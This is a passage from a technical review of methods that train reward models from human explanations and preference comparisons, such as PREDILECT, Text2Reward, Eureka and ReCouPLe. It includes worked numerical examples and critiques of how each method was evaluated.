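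The most informative control used the judgements without the boxes. The program blurred each judged image entirely or cropped it at random, both standard ways to get more out of a limited supply of images. Neither helped, and in some tasks they made the agent worse. In Pong, the ball covers only a few pixels, and a heavy blur may remove it. The gain in EXPAND therefore comes from knowing which parts of the image to protect rather than from having more images.

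In Pixel-Taxi and Pong, Guan and colleagues tried one, five and twelve copies per judgement and found that more copies helped only slightly. So most of the benefit came from the first contrast between a sharp object and a blurred background. They also ran an ablation, which removes one component at a time. Using the copies in only the advantage loss or only the invariance loss was already much better than having no explanations, and using them in both was better still.

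### Swapping what went unmentioned

EXPAND works on pixels and single actions, whereas *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses preference comparisons between options that come with a list of features. Its main example is the mushroom-foraging task that Sumers and colleagues used. Each mushroom has features such as colour, shape and smell, and its reward is a weighted sum of those features. The task ends after one choice, so there is no trajectory and the agent only has to learn the weights.

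The method asks for more than a choice between two mushrooms. It also asks about each feature separately: do you prefer the colour of A or of B? The size of A or of B? The reward model gives every feature its own score, and the same Bradley-Terry formula that links total scores to choices also links each feature's score to the answer about that feature. Training minimises a weighted mix of the two losses,

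$$L = (1 - \beta)\, L_{\text{options}} + \beta\, L_{\text{features}}$$

and a β of 0.5 consistently worked best. These answers help because they divide the credit. A person may prefer mushroom A despite its smell, and the overall choice would wrongly raise the score of that smell if nothing else corrected it.

The method also infers that any feature a person doesn't mention didn't affect their choice. Linguists use the word *pragmatics* for what listeners conclude from what a speaker says or leaves out. If someone explains a choice between two mushrooms by their colour and shape, for example, a listener will probably conclude that weight didn't matter. The method creates new examples by swapping the values of all the unmentioned features between the two options while keeping the label the same.

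In the paper's example, each option has two features. The person prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) and says the first feature, perhaps how poisonous a mushroom is, decided it. The program then swaps the two options' values for the second feature, which gives (0, 2) and (10, 1), and records that the person prefers (0, 2).

Let w₁ be the reward model's weight on poison and w₂ its weight on the other feature. In the original pair, the preferred mushroom leads by −10w₁ − w₂. A model with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = −3 gives poison no weight, yet it assigns the person's choice a probability of 0.95. In the new pair the lead is −10w₁ + w₂, and the same model assigns the recorded choice a probability of only 0.05. Because the second feature differs by the same amount in opposite directions in the two pairs, their combined loss is lowest when w₂ is exactly zero, which leaves only the weight on poison to explain the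 choice.

The program can either exchange or keep each of the k unmentioned features, which makes 2^k combinations. One combination changes nothing, so there are up to 2^k − 1 new pairs. Mushrooms in the experiments had six features, so naming one leaves five unmentioned and produces up to 31 new pairs. Naming three produces up to 7, and naming all six produces none. The real number is usually lower, because exchanging a feature changes nothing when both mushrooms have the same value for it.

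If the reward is a weighted sum, the 31 new pairs amount to a single statement, that five particular weights should be zero, so they provide less information than 31 separate judgements would. They can also distort the balance of the data, because the published algorithm adds each one to the training set as an ordinary example. A choice explained in one word can then count 32 times as much as a choice explained in full. This gives the most influence to short explanations, which are also the most likely to be incomplete.

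Peng and colleagues considered letting the unmentioned features take any possible value. With three values per feature and five features unmentioned, one comparison would yield nearly 60,000 pairs. This approach treats the features as irrelevant in general. Peng and colleagues instead used exchanges, which treat the features as irrelevant only for this pair and these values. Exchanges also stay closer to what the person saw.

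### Mushrooms and flights

The first test used a simulated user that answered every question according to the true reward and named exactly the features that reward depended on. Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that the learned reward assigned to the best option under the true reward, averaged over five training runs. They tested rewards that depended on one, three and all six features.

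The full method needed the fewest comparisons to reach an accurate reward in every case. Using only feature questions or only exchanges did somewhat worse, and plain comparisons did worst. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered, as expected from the count of new pairs. The paper also reports that exchanges helped when all six features mattered, which is hard to explain, since a user who names every feature leaves none to exchange. Perhaps some of the supposedly relevant features happened to get a weight of zero, which the experiment allowed.

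In the flight-booking test, the explanations were sentences that people had written for an earlier study, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". The flights had eight features, including price, airline and arrival time, and GPT-4 marked which of them each sentence referred to. Across 20 different rewards, the full method again reached higher accuracy with fewer examples than plain comparisons did, even though the sentences were untidy and GPT-4 may have made mistakes.

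Finally, 36 people recruited online taught mushroom preferences, 12 for each type of question, and the full method again performed best, especially when few features mattered. But the researchers gave these people a reward function, trained them to calculate a mushroom's score from it, and asked for choices and descriptions that fitted it rather than their own tastes. The people who described flights also worked from an assigned reward. Someone with the weights in front of them can see which features count and is unlikely to forget one. The results show that people can pass on reasons they already have in explicit form. It is a harder question whether people can find all the reasons behind a preference of their own, as the inference from silence requires.

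### What each method must know beforehand

Peng and colleagues' method needs a complete list of features before teaching starts, with a value for every option, and the program has to be able to change one feature without changing the rest. This is easy for mushrooms in an experiment, but for two drives on a highway, somebody has to decide in advance to record the number of lane changes, the average speed and the distance from lorries. If the reward model sees only that list, the drives created by exchanging features need not be physically possible, but a reward model that reads positions and speeds directly would need an actual drive with those features. Peng and colleagues add that exchanges are harder in text, where nobody can move the toxicity from one reply to another. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) handles this by having a language model rewrite an answer to improve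 or worsen one quality while trying to keep the others constant.

EXPAND needs only a picture and a person who can point, not a list of features, and the object detector only saves work. However, people can identify only what has a location on the screen, so a passenger can't mark the fact that the car has changed lanes four times. They also can't say which property of an object mattered. Drawing a rectangle around the large red toy box preserves both its size and its colour, so EXPAND could not separate the two explanations at the start of this section, whereas an exchange of listed features does so at once.

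The methods also differ in how strictly they apply the explanation, which matters if it is wrong. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) compared a strict and a gentle version. A robot arm learned from demonstrations paired with instructions such as "stay away from the laptop", and a language model decided which of 19 numbers describing the scene were relevant. The strict version set the irrelevant numbers to zero. The gentle one, much like EXPAND's invariance loss, only penalised the reward model if they affected its output. When the relevant numbers were known exactly, both versions beat a model that received the instruction as an ordinary input. When the language model chose them and made mistakes, the strict version did poorly even with more demonstrations, because it had deleted information it needed. The gentle version still did well, since the demonstrations could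 outweigh a mistaken penalty.

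## How is a sentence of free text turned into a training signal?

A program can use a marked feature, a box or a rule directly, but it has to interpret a sentence such as "it moved at a slower pace". Before that sentence can change the agent's behaviour, the system must determine which measurable part of the behaviour "pace" refers to, whether the speaker approved of the slower pace, and how much to change the reward.

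Approval is the easiest of these to recover. In 2017, Krening and colleagues used sentiment analysis, which classes text as positive or negative, to sort people's explanations into advice about what to do and warnings about what to avoid. But sentiment alone doesn't capture the reason behind a judgement. In a 2021 study, Sumers and colleagues let teachers write whatever they liked. According to *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024), the teachers mixed evaluative language (judgements), imperative language (instructions and corrections) and descriptive language (information about the task), which is where explanations belong. Sumers and colleagues tried a plain sentiment model, a more elaborate hand-built model based on what a speaker's choice of words implies, and a neural network that learned to infer the teacher's rewards. The models that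 used more than sentiment did better in the experiments.

General-purpose language models have since made it much easier to interpret a sentence. Researchers use them to fill in a short form, to turn a comment into a direction in a space of trajectories, or to rewrite the program that computes the reward.

### Filling in a form

In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) collected ordinary preference comparisons and invited people to explain why they chose each clip. In their main study, a simulated robot tries to reach a star while crossing a corridor where three people are walking. One participant commented that the robot "was less close to hitting a human/wall and moved at a slower pace".

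GPT-4 receives this comment along with a short description of the task and a list of three features: distance to the goal, distance to humans, and speed. For each feature that the comment mentions, it fills in a sentiment (did the robot behave well in this respect?) and a magnitude (was the value high or low?). Here it returned two entries:

- distance to human, positive, high
- speed, positive, low

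A program then measures every listed feature at every step of the preferred clip. The numbers below are invented, and the example clip is shorter than the real clips, which had 50 steps each.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest person (metres) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Speed (metres per second) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Next, for each entry, a search finds one fixed-length stretch of steps, which Holk and colleagues call a highlight. If the length is two steps, the search picks steps 5 and 6 for "distance, high" and steps 3 and 4 for "speed, low". Both entries are positive, so both highlights are positive.

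Finally, the highlights enter the training of the reward model. The usual loss on the person's choice stays, and two terms join it:

$$L = L_{\text{choice}} - \alpha_{+} R(h^{+}) + \alpha_{-} R(h^{-})$$

R(h) is the total reward the model predicts over a highlight, with earlier steps discounted, and the two α's set how much the explanations count. Minimizing the loss raises the predicted reward in positive highlights and lowers it in negative ones. Holk and colleagues print the two signs reversed, which would penalize what people praised, so the formula here follows their stated aim.

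Suppose the reward model scores step 5 at 0.2 and step 6 at 0.3, and the discount is 0.9. The total for that highlight is 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.48, and training increases this total. The reward model's output stays between −1 and 1, so the total can't exceed 1.9. Without a limit like this, the extra term would reward ever larger scores.

The highlights also indicate which parts of a clip deserve credit. Holk and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers clip B but remarks that the robot needn't have gone so close to a group of people. The comparison alone would give some credit to everything in B, including the close pass. A negative highlight lowers the reward for the close pass but keeps the preference for B.

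PREDILECT also infers nothing from what people leave out, whereas the method of Peng and colleagues swaps unmentioned features. If a person forgets to mention a feature, PREDILECT loses some information but doesn't learn anything false.

The invented clip also shows a weakness of the method. The robot was slowest in steps 3 and 4, when it was also closest to a person, as one would expect of a robot that brakes to let someone pass. The reward model is trained to raise the reward for those two steps, but it never receives the word "speed", the feature named in the explanation. It could just as well learn to reward a spurious feature, such as being 0.9 metres from a person. Other comparisons and highlights may correct this, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

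The search for a large distance also poorly matches what the person probably meant. "Less close to hitting a human" compares the robot's nearest approach in the two clips. Steps 5 and 6 come after the robot has passed everyone.

### What PREDILECT's tests cover

Holk and colleagues first tested PREDILECT on two standard simulated tasks: Reacher, in which an arm moves its tip to a target, and Cheetah, in which a two-legged body runs forward. A program stood in for the user, comparing clips by their true reward and making a mistake 10% of the time. To simulate an explanation, it checked whether one feature had passed a threshold and, if so, marked that feature for highlighting. Because the program wrote no sentences, these tests didn't use the language model. PREDILECT learned faster on both tasks with 200 comparisons than a method using only comparisons did with 400.

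The features make this result less impressive than it looks. The program tracked forward speed in Cheetah and distance to the target in Reacher, which mostly make up the true reward in the usual versions of these tasks, so the simulated user was more or less identifying the reward. Even so, highlights alone weren't enough. In Cheetah, the agent's final reward was 2,378 with both comparisons and highlights, but 635 with 200 sets of highlights alone and 968 with 400 sets.

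For the corridor study, Holk and colleagues recruited 43 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and excluded three who failed an attention check. That left two groups of 20. Everyone judged 20 pairs of clips, giving 400 preferences per group, and one group could also type reasons. The robot trained with reasons settled at a reward just above 0.8, and the one trained without them at about 0.6.

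People expressed no preference for about one pair in seven and wrote a reason for 61% of the preferences they did express, so only around half of the 400 comparisons had an explanation. GPT-4 agreed with a human labeller about the feature in roughly 86% of cases. An improvement from such patchy explanations is encouraging, but Holk and colleagues don't state which reward function produced the scores of 0.8 and 0.6. If each robot was scored by the reward it had learned, the two scores are not on the same scale. Asking the participants to watch the finished robots and say which they preferred would have settled which was better, but nobody did this.

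In a variant of the study, the researchers kept only the features related to safety, such as the distance to people and walls. The resulting robot, which could adjust a simulated repulsion between itself and people, kept that repulsion higher than the robot trained on comparisons alone. Holk and colleagues present this as a way to tailor behaviour to what users describe. It also lets whoever writes the feature list decide which of the users' reasons count. In this variant, the explanation "I prefer video A because of the fast speed" would have had no influence.

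### A comment as a direction

In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) show the person one trajectory instead of two and ask for a comment such as "move farther from the stove". This is strictly a correction, but it names a feature and a direction, so it conveys much the same information as "bad, because it passed too close to the stove".

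Their system places trajectories and comments in one shared space. A neural network turns each trajectory into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be read as a point in the space, written φ. A language model called T5 turns each comment into an arrow, written ψ. The training data are pairs of trajectories, A and B, with a sentence that describes how B differs from A. Training tries to make the sentence's arrow point the same way as the arrow from A to B, by minimising

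$$L_{\text{align}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\psi \cdot (\phi_B - \phi_A)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The function σ is the one that turns a difference in scores into a probability in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose the embedding space has two dimensions, distance from the stove and speed. A real embedding has more dimensions, and they have no names. If A is at (0.2, 0.5) and B is at (0.8, 0.4), the arrow from A to B is (0.6, −0.1). If the arrow for "move farther from the stove" is (1, 0), the dot product of the two arrows is 0.6 and the loss is 0.44. If the sentence's arrow pointed the opposite way, the loss would be 1.04, and training would turn the arrow around.

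These sentences describe differences, not preferences. Someone can label B as "faster" without wanting a faster robot, so the same data can serve users with opposite preferences.

Yang and colleagues tested the embedding on two simulated tasks, lifting a cube in Robosuite and pressing a button in Meta-World. They wrote short lists of comments by hand for features such as height and speed, used GPT-3.5 to expand them to more than 600 sentences per task, and automatically matched the sentences to pairs of trajectories. On held-out trajectories and sentences, the comment's vector pointed broadly in the right direction in 84.9% of cases for Robosuite and 82.9% for Meta-World. When they froze T5 and trained only the trajectory network, accuracy dropped to 76% and 73%. T5's general training on English was evidently not enough, and it also needed training on what the comments meant for these robots.

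### Two lessons from one comment

Once the space exists, the system can learn a particular user's reward. The user watches a trajectory at φ and makes a comment with arrow ψ. The system then imagines an improved trajectory at φ + ψ. Nobody has to produce this trajectory, because the reward model scores points in the space. The first part of the loss treats the comment as a preference for the imagined trajectory over the real one:

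$$L_{\text{explicit}} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(\phi + \psi) - r(\phi)\big)$$

The second part uses the fact that the person could have said something else. If they cared more about speed, they would presumably have said "move faster". So the system draws k other comments from a pool, with arrows ψ₁ to ψ_k, and treats the actual comment as better than each of them:

$$L_{\text{implicit}} = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln \sigma\big(r(\phi + \psi) - r(\phi + \psi_j)\big)$$

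Training minimises the sum of the two, averaged over all the comments a person has made.

Suppose that, in the earlier two-dimensional space, the reward model gives 2 points per unit of distance from the stove and 3 per unit of speed. After the comment about the stove, the explicit loss is only 0.13, because more distance does raise the reward. The implicit loss, with "move faster" as the one alternative, is 1.31, because these weights make a comment about speed more likely. With the weights reversed, the losses fall to 0.05 and 0.31. The explicit loss trains the model to reward distance, and the implicit loss trains it to reward an increase in distance more than an increase in speed.

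This inference from silence is milder than the one Peng and colleagues make, because it assumes only that changing the other features would have helped less. It can still mislead, since someone who cares most about speed will talk about the stove if the robot already moves at the right speed. A flexible reward model can learn that extra speed has no value beyond some point, but it needs comments on a variety of trajectories.

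With simulated users, the two-part loss did better than either part alone, and learning from comments was faster than learning from comparisons. The simulated users were programs with a fixed weight for each feature. They tended to comment on the feature that most needed improvement, using a random sentence about it from the prepared lists. Each result covers three users, with three random seeds per user.

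Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler method that uses the space without learning a reward. After each comment, the robot switches to the stored trajectory that lies most nearly in the comment's direction. The robot's choices improved at first but never reached the best trajectory. Because each step uses only the latest comment, the robot can cycle between trajectories that are good in different ways.

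Ten people then tried both kinds of feedback on a real robot arm that had to take a spoon off a wall without passing over a pan. Everyone gave 20 comments and 20 comparisons, with half starting on each, and rated the robot's best trajectory after every five. Although ratings dipped between the fifth and tenth comment, they were higher overall with comments, by a statistically significant margin. In the final survey, comments scored 23.9% higher on average than comparisons. Eight people found comments adaptable, against three for comparisons, and nine found them time-efficient, against one. Eight people found comparisons convenient, against six for comments.

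The study had only ten participants, and its task was easier for the language model than interpreting ordinary conversation would be. The researchers had built the training sentences around three features: the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon. The instruction sheet gave participants a sample comment for each: "move faster," "avoid the pan better," and one about being more adept with the spoon. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't handle comments about objects missing from its training data.

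### Rewriting the reward program

A reward function can also be a short computer program, and language models are good at editing programs. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a task in plain words and a list of the simulator's available variables and functions, and asked for Python code that computes the reward. They trained an agent with that code, watched a video of the agent, and wrote a comment. GPT-4 used the comment to revise the code, and training started again.

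In one task, a robot arm had to put cube A on cube B and let go. It stacked the cube but kept hold of it. GPT-4's first reward program gave about 3 points for each step of holding the cube in the right place and 5 for each step after a successful release, so the correct behaviour already earned the most. But if the gripper opened while the cube was still moving or slightly out of place, the reward dropped to about 1, which discouraged an agent learning by trial and error from letting go.

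The comment was that the robot should release cube A after stacking it. GPT-4's revision gave about 5 points for holding the cube still in place and 10 for letting go, which widened the gap from 2 points to 5. This edit mainly made the best behaviour easier to find, whereas ITERS changed which behaviour scored best.

The arm now succeeded only sometimes, and the next comment asked for a "denser reward", meaning one that rewards more of the small steps. Most people would not know to ask for that. Xie and colleagues describe their method as open to users with no knowledge of programming, but they wrote the comments themselves, although they did not look at the code. When GPT-4 had started with an expert's reward program for a similar task as an example, the success rate rose from zero to nearly 100% after two comments. Without an example, it improved less. Each result is an average over three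 programs. The experiment did not test whether GPT-4 would improve by trying again without a comment, so some of the gain may come from having a second and third attempt.

A comment can also supply a detail that the original request left out. When GPT-4 was asked to make a four-legged robot lie down, it wrote a reward that made the robot lie on a different side from the one the user wanted. The request hadn't specified a side, so writing rewards more skillfully would not have helped. One sentence about which side should face down corrected the pose.

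### A penalty that went missing

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) normally revises reward code without people. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs, a simulator trains an agent on each, and the best program goes back to GPT-4 with a summary of how each part of the reward changed during training. Choosing the best program requires a formula for success, and there is no obvious formula for running naturally. When the system taught a simulated humanoid to run, a person's comments replaced both the formula and the summary.

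The comments show how the editing works and how it can fail. At one point the robot's legs alternated but its torso was very low, and the person compared it to a duck walk. GPT-4 doubled the reward for an upright torso, added a penalty for a low one, and added a reward for height. The robot then hopped along on one foot. GPT-4's program had a term labelled as a reward for alternating leg movements, but it measured only how far apart two joint readings were at each moment, which didn't require the legs to take turns.

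After a complaint about the hopping, GPT-4 added penalties for using the legs unequally and for spinning. In the same edit, it removed the low-torso penalty from the round before and the reward for height. The person noticed the missing penalty and asked for it back, and GPT-4 restored it. It did not restore the height reward, which nobody had mentioned.

Only someone who reads reward code could have made that last request. A user who only watched videos might have seen the duck walk come back for no visible reason. But the person could spot the omission because the reward was readable, unlike a neural network's weights.

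Ma and colleagues showed 20 people who had not worked on the project two videos, one of a robot trained with the comments and one of a robot trained on the best reward the automatic system had found. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, although it ran a little slower. This is a better test than a score because people judged the behaviour itself, but it covered only one task and one sequence of comments, from someone who evidently understood reward design.

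A later system, described by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, again generates feedback without a person, using training statistics and the agent's best and worst trajectories. Before training on a new reward program, the system checks whether the program scores successful trajectories above failed ones, step for step, and returns it to the language model if it doesn't. On 10 of 12 robot tasks, the resulting agents matched or beat agents trained on expert-written rewards.

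The check depends on knowing which trajectories succeeded, so it can't replace a person who thinks a gait looks wrong. But it could support that person if the system stored their earlier judgements, such as that an upright run is better than the duck walk, and tested every new program against them. A program without the low-torso penalty might well have failed such a test before anyone retrained the robot.

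### What has to exist before the first comment

One of the example explanations for the highway car was "I prefer this one because it only changes lanes when it has to". None of these systems has been tried on it, but the way each one works suggests what would happen:

| Approach | Needed beforehand | What the sentence would probably become | Meaning lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a form (Holk and colleagues) | A list of features and a way to measure each one | "Lane changes, positive, low", and more reward during the steadiest part of the clip | "When it has to"; how the two clips compare |
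| A direction in a shared space (Yang and colleagues) | Hundreds of trajectories, paired with sentences about their differences | An arrow towards fewer lane changes | "When it has to"; how many fewer |
| Editing reward code (Xie and colleagues, Ma and colleagues) | Readable variables for whatever people may mention | A penalty for changing lanes while the lane ahead is clear | Anything that no variable measures |

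The condition is most of what the passenger meant, and only code can easily express it. The form has no field for it. A comment's arrow has roughly the same length whether the person wrote "a little farther" or "much farther", and it has to apply from wherever the current trajectory is.

The two methods need more similar preparation than it seems. Yang and colleagues stress that their network needs no hand-designed features, but they used such features to generate the training sentences for both the simulations and the real arm, so training still relied on a feature list. Text2Reward needs every relevant object to appear as a variable with a position. A simulator provides these variables automatically, but for the real robot arm, Xie and colleagues had to add a depth camera and an image-recognition model to estimate where the cubes were.

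Language models released since 2024 would probably fill in forms more accurately and drop fewer penalties, but they can't supply a missing measurement. If a passenger says the car's driving made them nervous and the simulator records only positions and speeds, the language model has to choose a stand-in, such as the distance to the car in front. In Text2Reward's tests, GPT-4 sometimes used a variable that didn't exist. That mistake produces an error message when the code runs, but a badly chosen stand-in doesn't.

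The approaches also differ in how much weight they give a single comment. A highlight or an imagined trajectory is one piece of evidence among many, and enough contrary comparisons or comments can outweigh it. An edit to the reward code takes full effect immediately and stays until a person or a later edit removes it.

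## Do explanations help a judgement carry over to new situations?

A reward model can correctly predict comparisons outside its training data and still be useless for training an agent. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a reward model trained to score a simulated robot arm that had to touch a target. The model picked the better trajectory in 96.6% of new pairs, but an arm trained on its scores folded up and spun at high speed.

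### High accuracy, poor behaviour

The comparisons came from a simulated user with access to the true reward. Tien and colleagues trained an expert agent on that reward, then replaced none, some or all of its actions with random ones. This gave 324 trajectories, and pairing each with every other gave 52,326 comparisons. They trained a reward model on the comparisons, trained a new agent on the reward model for a million steps, and measured how often this new agent succeeded.

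| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (touch a target) | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding (bring food to a patient's mouth) | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching (scratch a spot on a patient's arm) | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing agent than for the expert (45 versus 3 in Reacher). The agents had learned to do well under the reward model, so their failure came from errors in that model.

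In Reacher's training data, joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives 1 point for touching the target and 0.02 points per unit of joint speed. If speeds in the training data differ by at most 5 units, speed never changes a score by more than 0.1 and rarely affects a prediction. But an arm that spins at 200 units gets 4 points for speed alone. Joint speed is a spurious feature, and the agent found behaviour far outside the training data where speed dominates the score. When Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that did not affect the true reward, including joint speeds, the arm did much better.

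More comparisons did not reliably fix the problem. Increasing them from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in Feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in itch scratching. HalfCheetah, a running task, was a partial exception. With 7,140 comparisons, the reward model gave the expert about the same score as the agent trained with that model, and with 52,326 it gave the expert a higher score. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task's very simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

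One simulated user chose with some randomness and mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. These mistakes sharply reduced the agents' performance, although test accuracy stayed high.

### Which errors could an explanation correct?

Reacher looks like the easy case. "Because the tip ended up nearer the target" names distance and gives joint speed no role.

Feeding is harder. Most trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned to reward how far back the spoon was instead of how close it was to the mouth. A spoon behind the patient's head scored better than one at the lips. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help because the spoon's position relative to the mouth is relevant. An explanation such as "because the spoon got closer to the mouth" would name a feature the model already used, and would correct the error only if the system already interpreted "closer" as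 applying from both sides.

In itch scratching, the reward model had every measurement it needed but failed to combine contact, movement and force to detect a scratch. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched. The explanation "Because it actually scratched" might have the same effect, if the system could build that input from the sentence. No explanation could have helped in another version of Feeding, in which the reward model received no information about the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and the success rate was 4%, compared with 97% when the model received this information.

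Later reward models still have this problem. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a language-based reward model that had to find the odd one out among five foods. In its training examples, four of the five always came from the same group, such as fruits. The model seems to have learned to pick whatever was not a fruit, and it often did no better than chance on other groups. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also traces unreliable judgements to reward models depending too heavily on certain features.

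### ReCouPLe: splitting the score in two

Hwang and colleagues built ReCouPLe to deal with spurious features, the problem illustrated earlier by their red and blue toy boxes. Like the system of Yang and colleagues, it represents trajectories and sentences as vectors in the same space. T5, a language model whose weights stay fixed, turns the task description into a vector θ and the explanation into a vector ψ. A second network, the only part that learns, turns each trajectory into a vector φ. The reward is the dot product φ · θ.

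ReCouPLe treats the explanation's vector as an axis and splits the trajectory's vector into a part along that axis and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\psi \cdot \psi}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

The reward splits in the same way, into an explained part r∥ = φ∥ · θ and a remainder r⊥ = φ⊥ · θ.

In a two-dimensional example, the explanation is (1, 0) and the task is (1, 1). The person prefers trajectory A, at (2, 3), to trajectory B, at (1, 0).

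| | A | B | A's lead | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Explained part | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Remainder | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.95 |

The loss on the full reward is only 0.02, so the model would learn almost nothing more from this comparison. But most of A's lead comes from something the person didn't mention. ReCouPLe therefore applies the Bradley-Terry loss only to the explained part of the reward, where the loss is 0.31, and training widens A's lead along the explanation's axis.

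Another loss term limits the remainder, and it comes in two variants. Writing Δ∥ and Δ⊥ for the preferred trajectory's leads on the explained part and the remainder, they are

$$L_{\text{strict}} = \Delta_{\perp}^2, \qquad L_{\text{loose}} = -\ln \sigma(\Delta_{\parallel} - \Delta_{\perp}) - \ln \sigma(\Delta_{\parallel} + \Delta_{\perp})$$

The strict variant (ReCouPLe-EC, for equality constraint) penalises any difference in the remainder. Here the difference is 3, so the penalty is 9. The loose variant (ReCouPLe-IC, for inequality constraint) requires only that the explained part contribute more to the lead than the remainder does, and its loss here is 2.15. If the explained part's lead grew to 4 while the remainder's stayed at 3, the loose loss would drop to 0.31, but the strict penalty would stay at 9. The strict variant therefore assumes that whatever the person left out made no difference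 to this choice, much as Peng and colleagues do when they exchange unmentioned features.

A final term penalises the model if the explained part makes up more than a set share of a trajectory's score. Without it, the explained part could come to make up the whole reward, leaving out whatever else matters for the task.

Nothing in these formulas makes the axis for "the cube is larger" represent size. T5 fixes the direction of the axis, but the network learns which properties of a trajectory to represent along it. If every training pair showed a large red cube and a small blue one, the network could represent redness there and still satisfy every term. To learn size, it needs a second task that has the same explanation but in which the large cube is blue. Size is then the simplest property that fits both tasks. The explanation links the preferences in the two tasks, and the contrast between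 the tasks separates size from colour.

### Swapping the colours

Hwang and colleagues tested this in ManiSkill, a robot simulator. An arm faces two cubes, and the preferred trajectory is always the one that handles the larger cube. During training, the larger cube is red when the task is to pick it up or pull it, and blue when the task is to place it in a bin or push it. The test swaps the colours. A program made the choices and always gave the same explanation, that the cube is larger. Each task had 1,000 comparisons when the models received the cubes' measurements directly and 500 when they received camera images.

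The table gives accuracy after the swap, averaged over three training runs. The multi-task models were trained on two tasks at once, Pick with Place for measurements and Pick with Push for images.

| Method | Pick | Place | Pick, images | Push, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, one task | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons, two tasks | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Explanation as an extra score | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
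| ReCouPLe, strict | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| ReCouPLe, loose | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.93 |

All of these models were right at least 83% of the time with the training colours. The models that scored 0.17 were well below chance, so they were mostly choosing the wrong cube, as a model that chooses by colour would.

The improvement from 0.54 to 0.82 on Pick reflects both the explanations and the addition of a second task. The second row is a fairer baseline because it uses the same two tasks and its task descriptions already contain the word "larger". Compared with that row, the explanations still add 22 percentage points on Pick and 12 on Place.

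Explanations are not enough by themselves. The method in the third row, adapted from the pragmatic feature preferences of Peng and colleagues, trains the model to score the preferred trajectory higher on both the explanation and the task, but doesn't limit the remainder, the unexplained part of the score. When the models received measurements, this method barely improved on plain comparisons. When Hwang and colleagues removed the limit on the remainder from ReCouPLe, average accuracy on the swapped colours fell from 0.87 to 0.73, close to the 0.71 of comparisons alone. Most of the benefit therefore comes from preventing the remainder from accounting for the choice.

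Adding more plain comparisons helped less than adding explanations. On Pick, plain comparisons from two tasks reached 0.57 with 200 per task and 0.69 with 2,000. The strict variant reached 0.73 with 200 and 0.91 with 2,000, and it kept much of its advantage when only some comparisons had explanations.

Rewording the explanation did not reduce accuracy. Hwang and colleagues replaced the single sentence with 16 versions per task, including "cube is bigger", "red cube is larger" and "smaller cube is not picked". The strict variant's accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.87 on Pick and from 0.94 to 0.97 on Place. Some of these sentences mention the misleading colour, which makes this a better test than synonyms alone. But every sentence pointed to the right cube for the right reason, and a program assigned the sentences.

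The advantage nearly disappears in one setting, where the models trained on all four tasks using measurements. After the swap, plain comparisons averaged 0.86 and the strict variant 0.88. Plain comparisons beat the strict variant on Pull, 0.91 to 0.86, and the loose variant on Pick, 0.71 to 0.60. Models trained on four tasks with different colour patterns apparently learn to ignore colour fairly well without explanations. Explanations still helped when the models used images, from which size is harder to extract. There, the strict variant averaged 0.985 over the four tasks and plain comparisons 0.705.

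### More than one true reason

Every preference in the cube tests had the same cause, and the two trajectories in a pair differed in little else, which suits the strict variant. The loose variant is for preferences with several possible causes, which Hwang and colleagues tested in the Meta-World simulator.

There the true reward was a sum of components, such as keeping a grip on a puck or moving it towards a goal. The simulated user preferred the segment with the higher total, then drew one component at random as the explanation. A component was more likely to be drawn if the preferred segment had a larger lead on it. With three components and leads of 2, 1 and 0, they would be chosen 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. This imitates a person who usually gives the main reason and sometimes a lesser one. Occasionally the simulated user could name a component on which the preferred segment was worse.

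In one experiment, the spurious feature was background colour. When the task was to push the puck, preferred trajectories had a blue background and the others a grey one. The colours were reversed when a wall was in the way. When the colours were swapped, a model trained on comparisons from both tasks had an accuracy of 0.37 without the wall and 0.23 with it. ReCouPLe's strict variant reached 0.71 and 0.76, and its loose variant 0.79 and 0.90. So ReCouPLe can handle several explanations per task, although the preferred trajectories were also much better executed, which made the true difference obvious.

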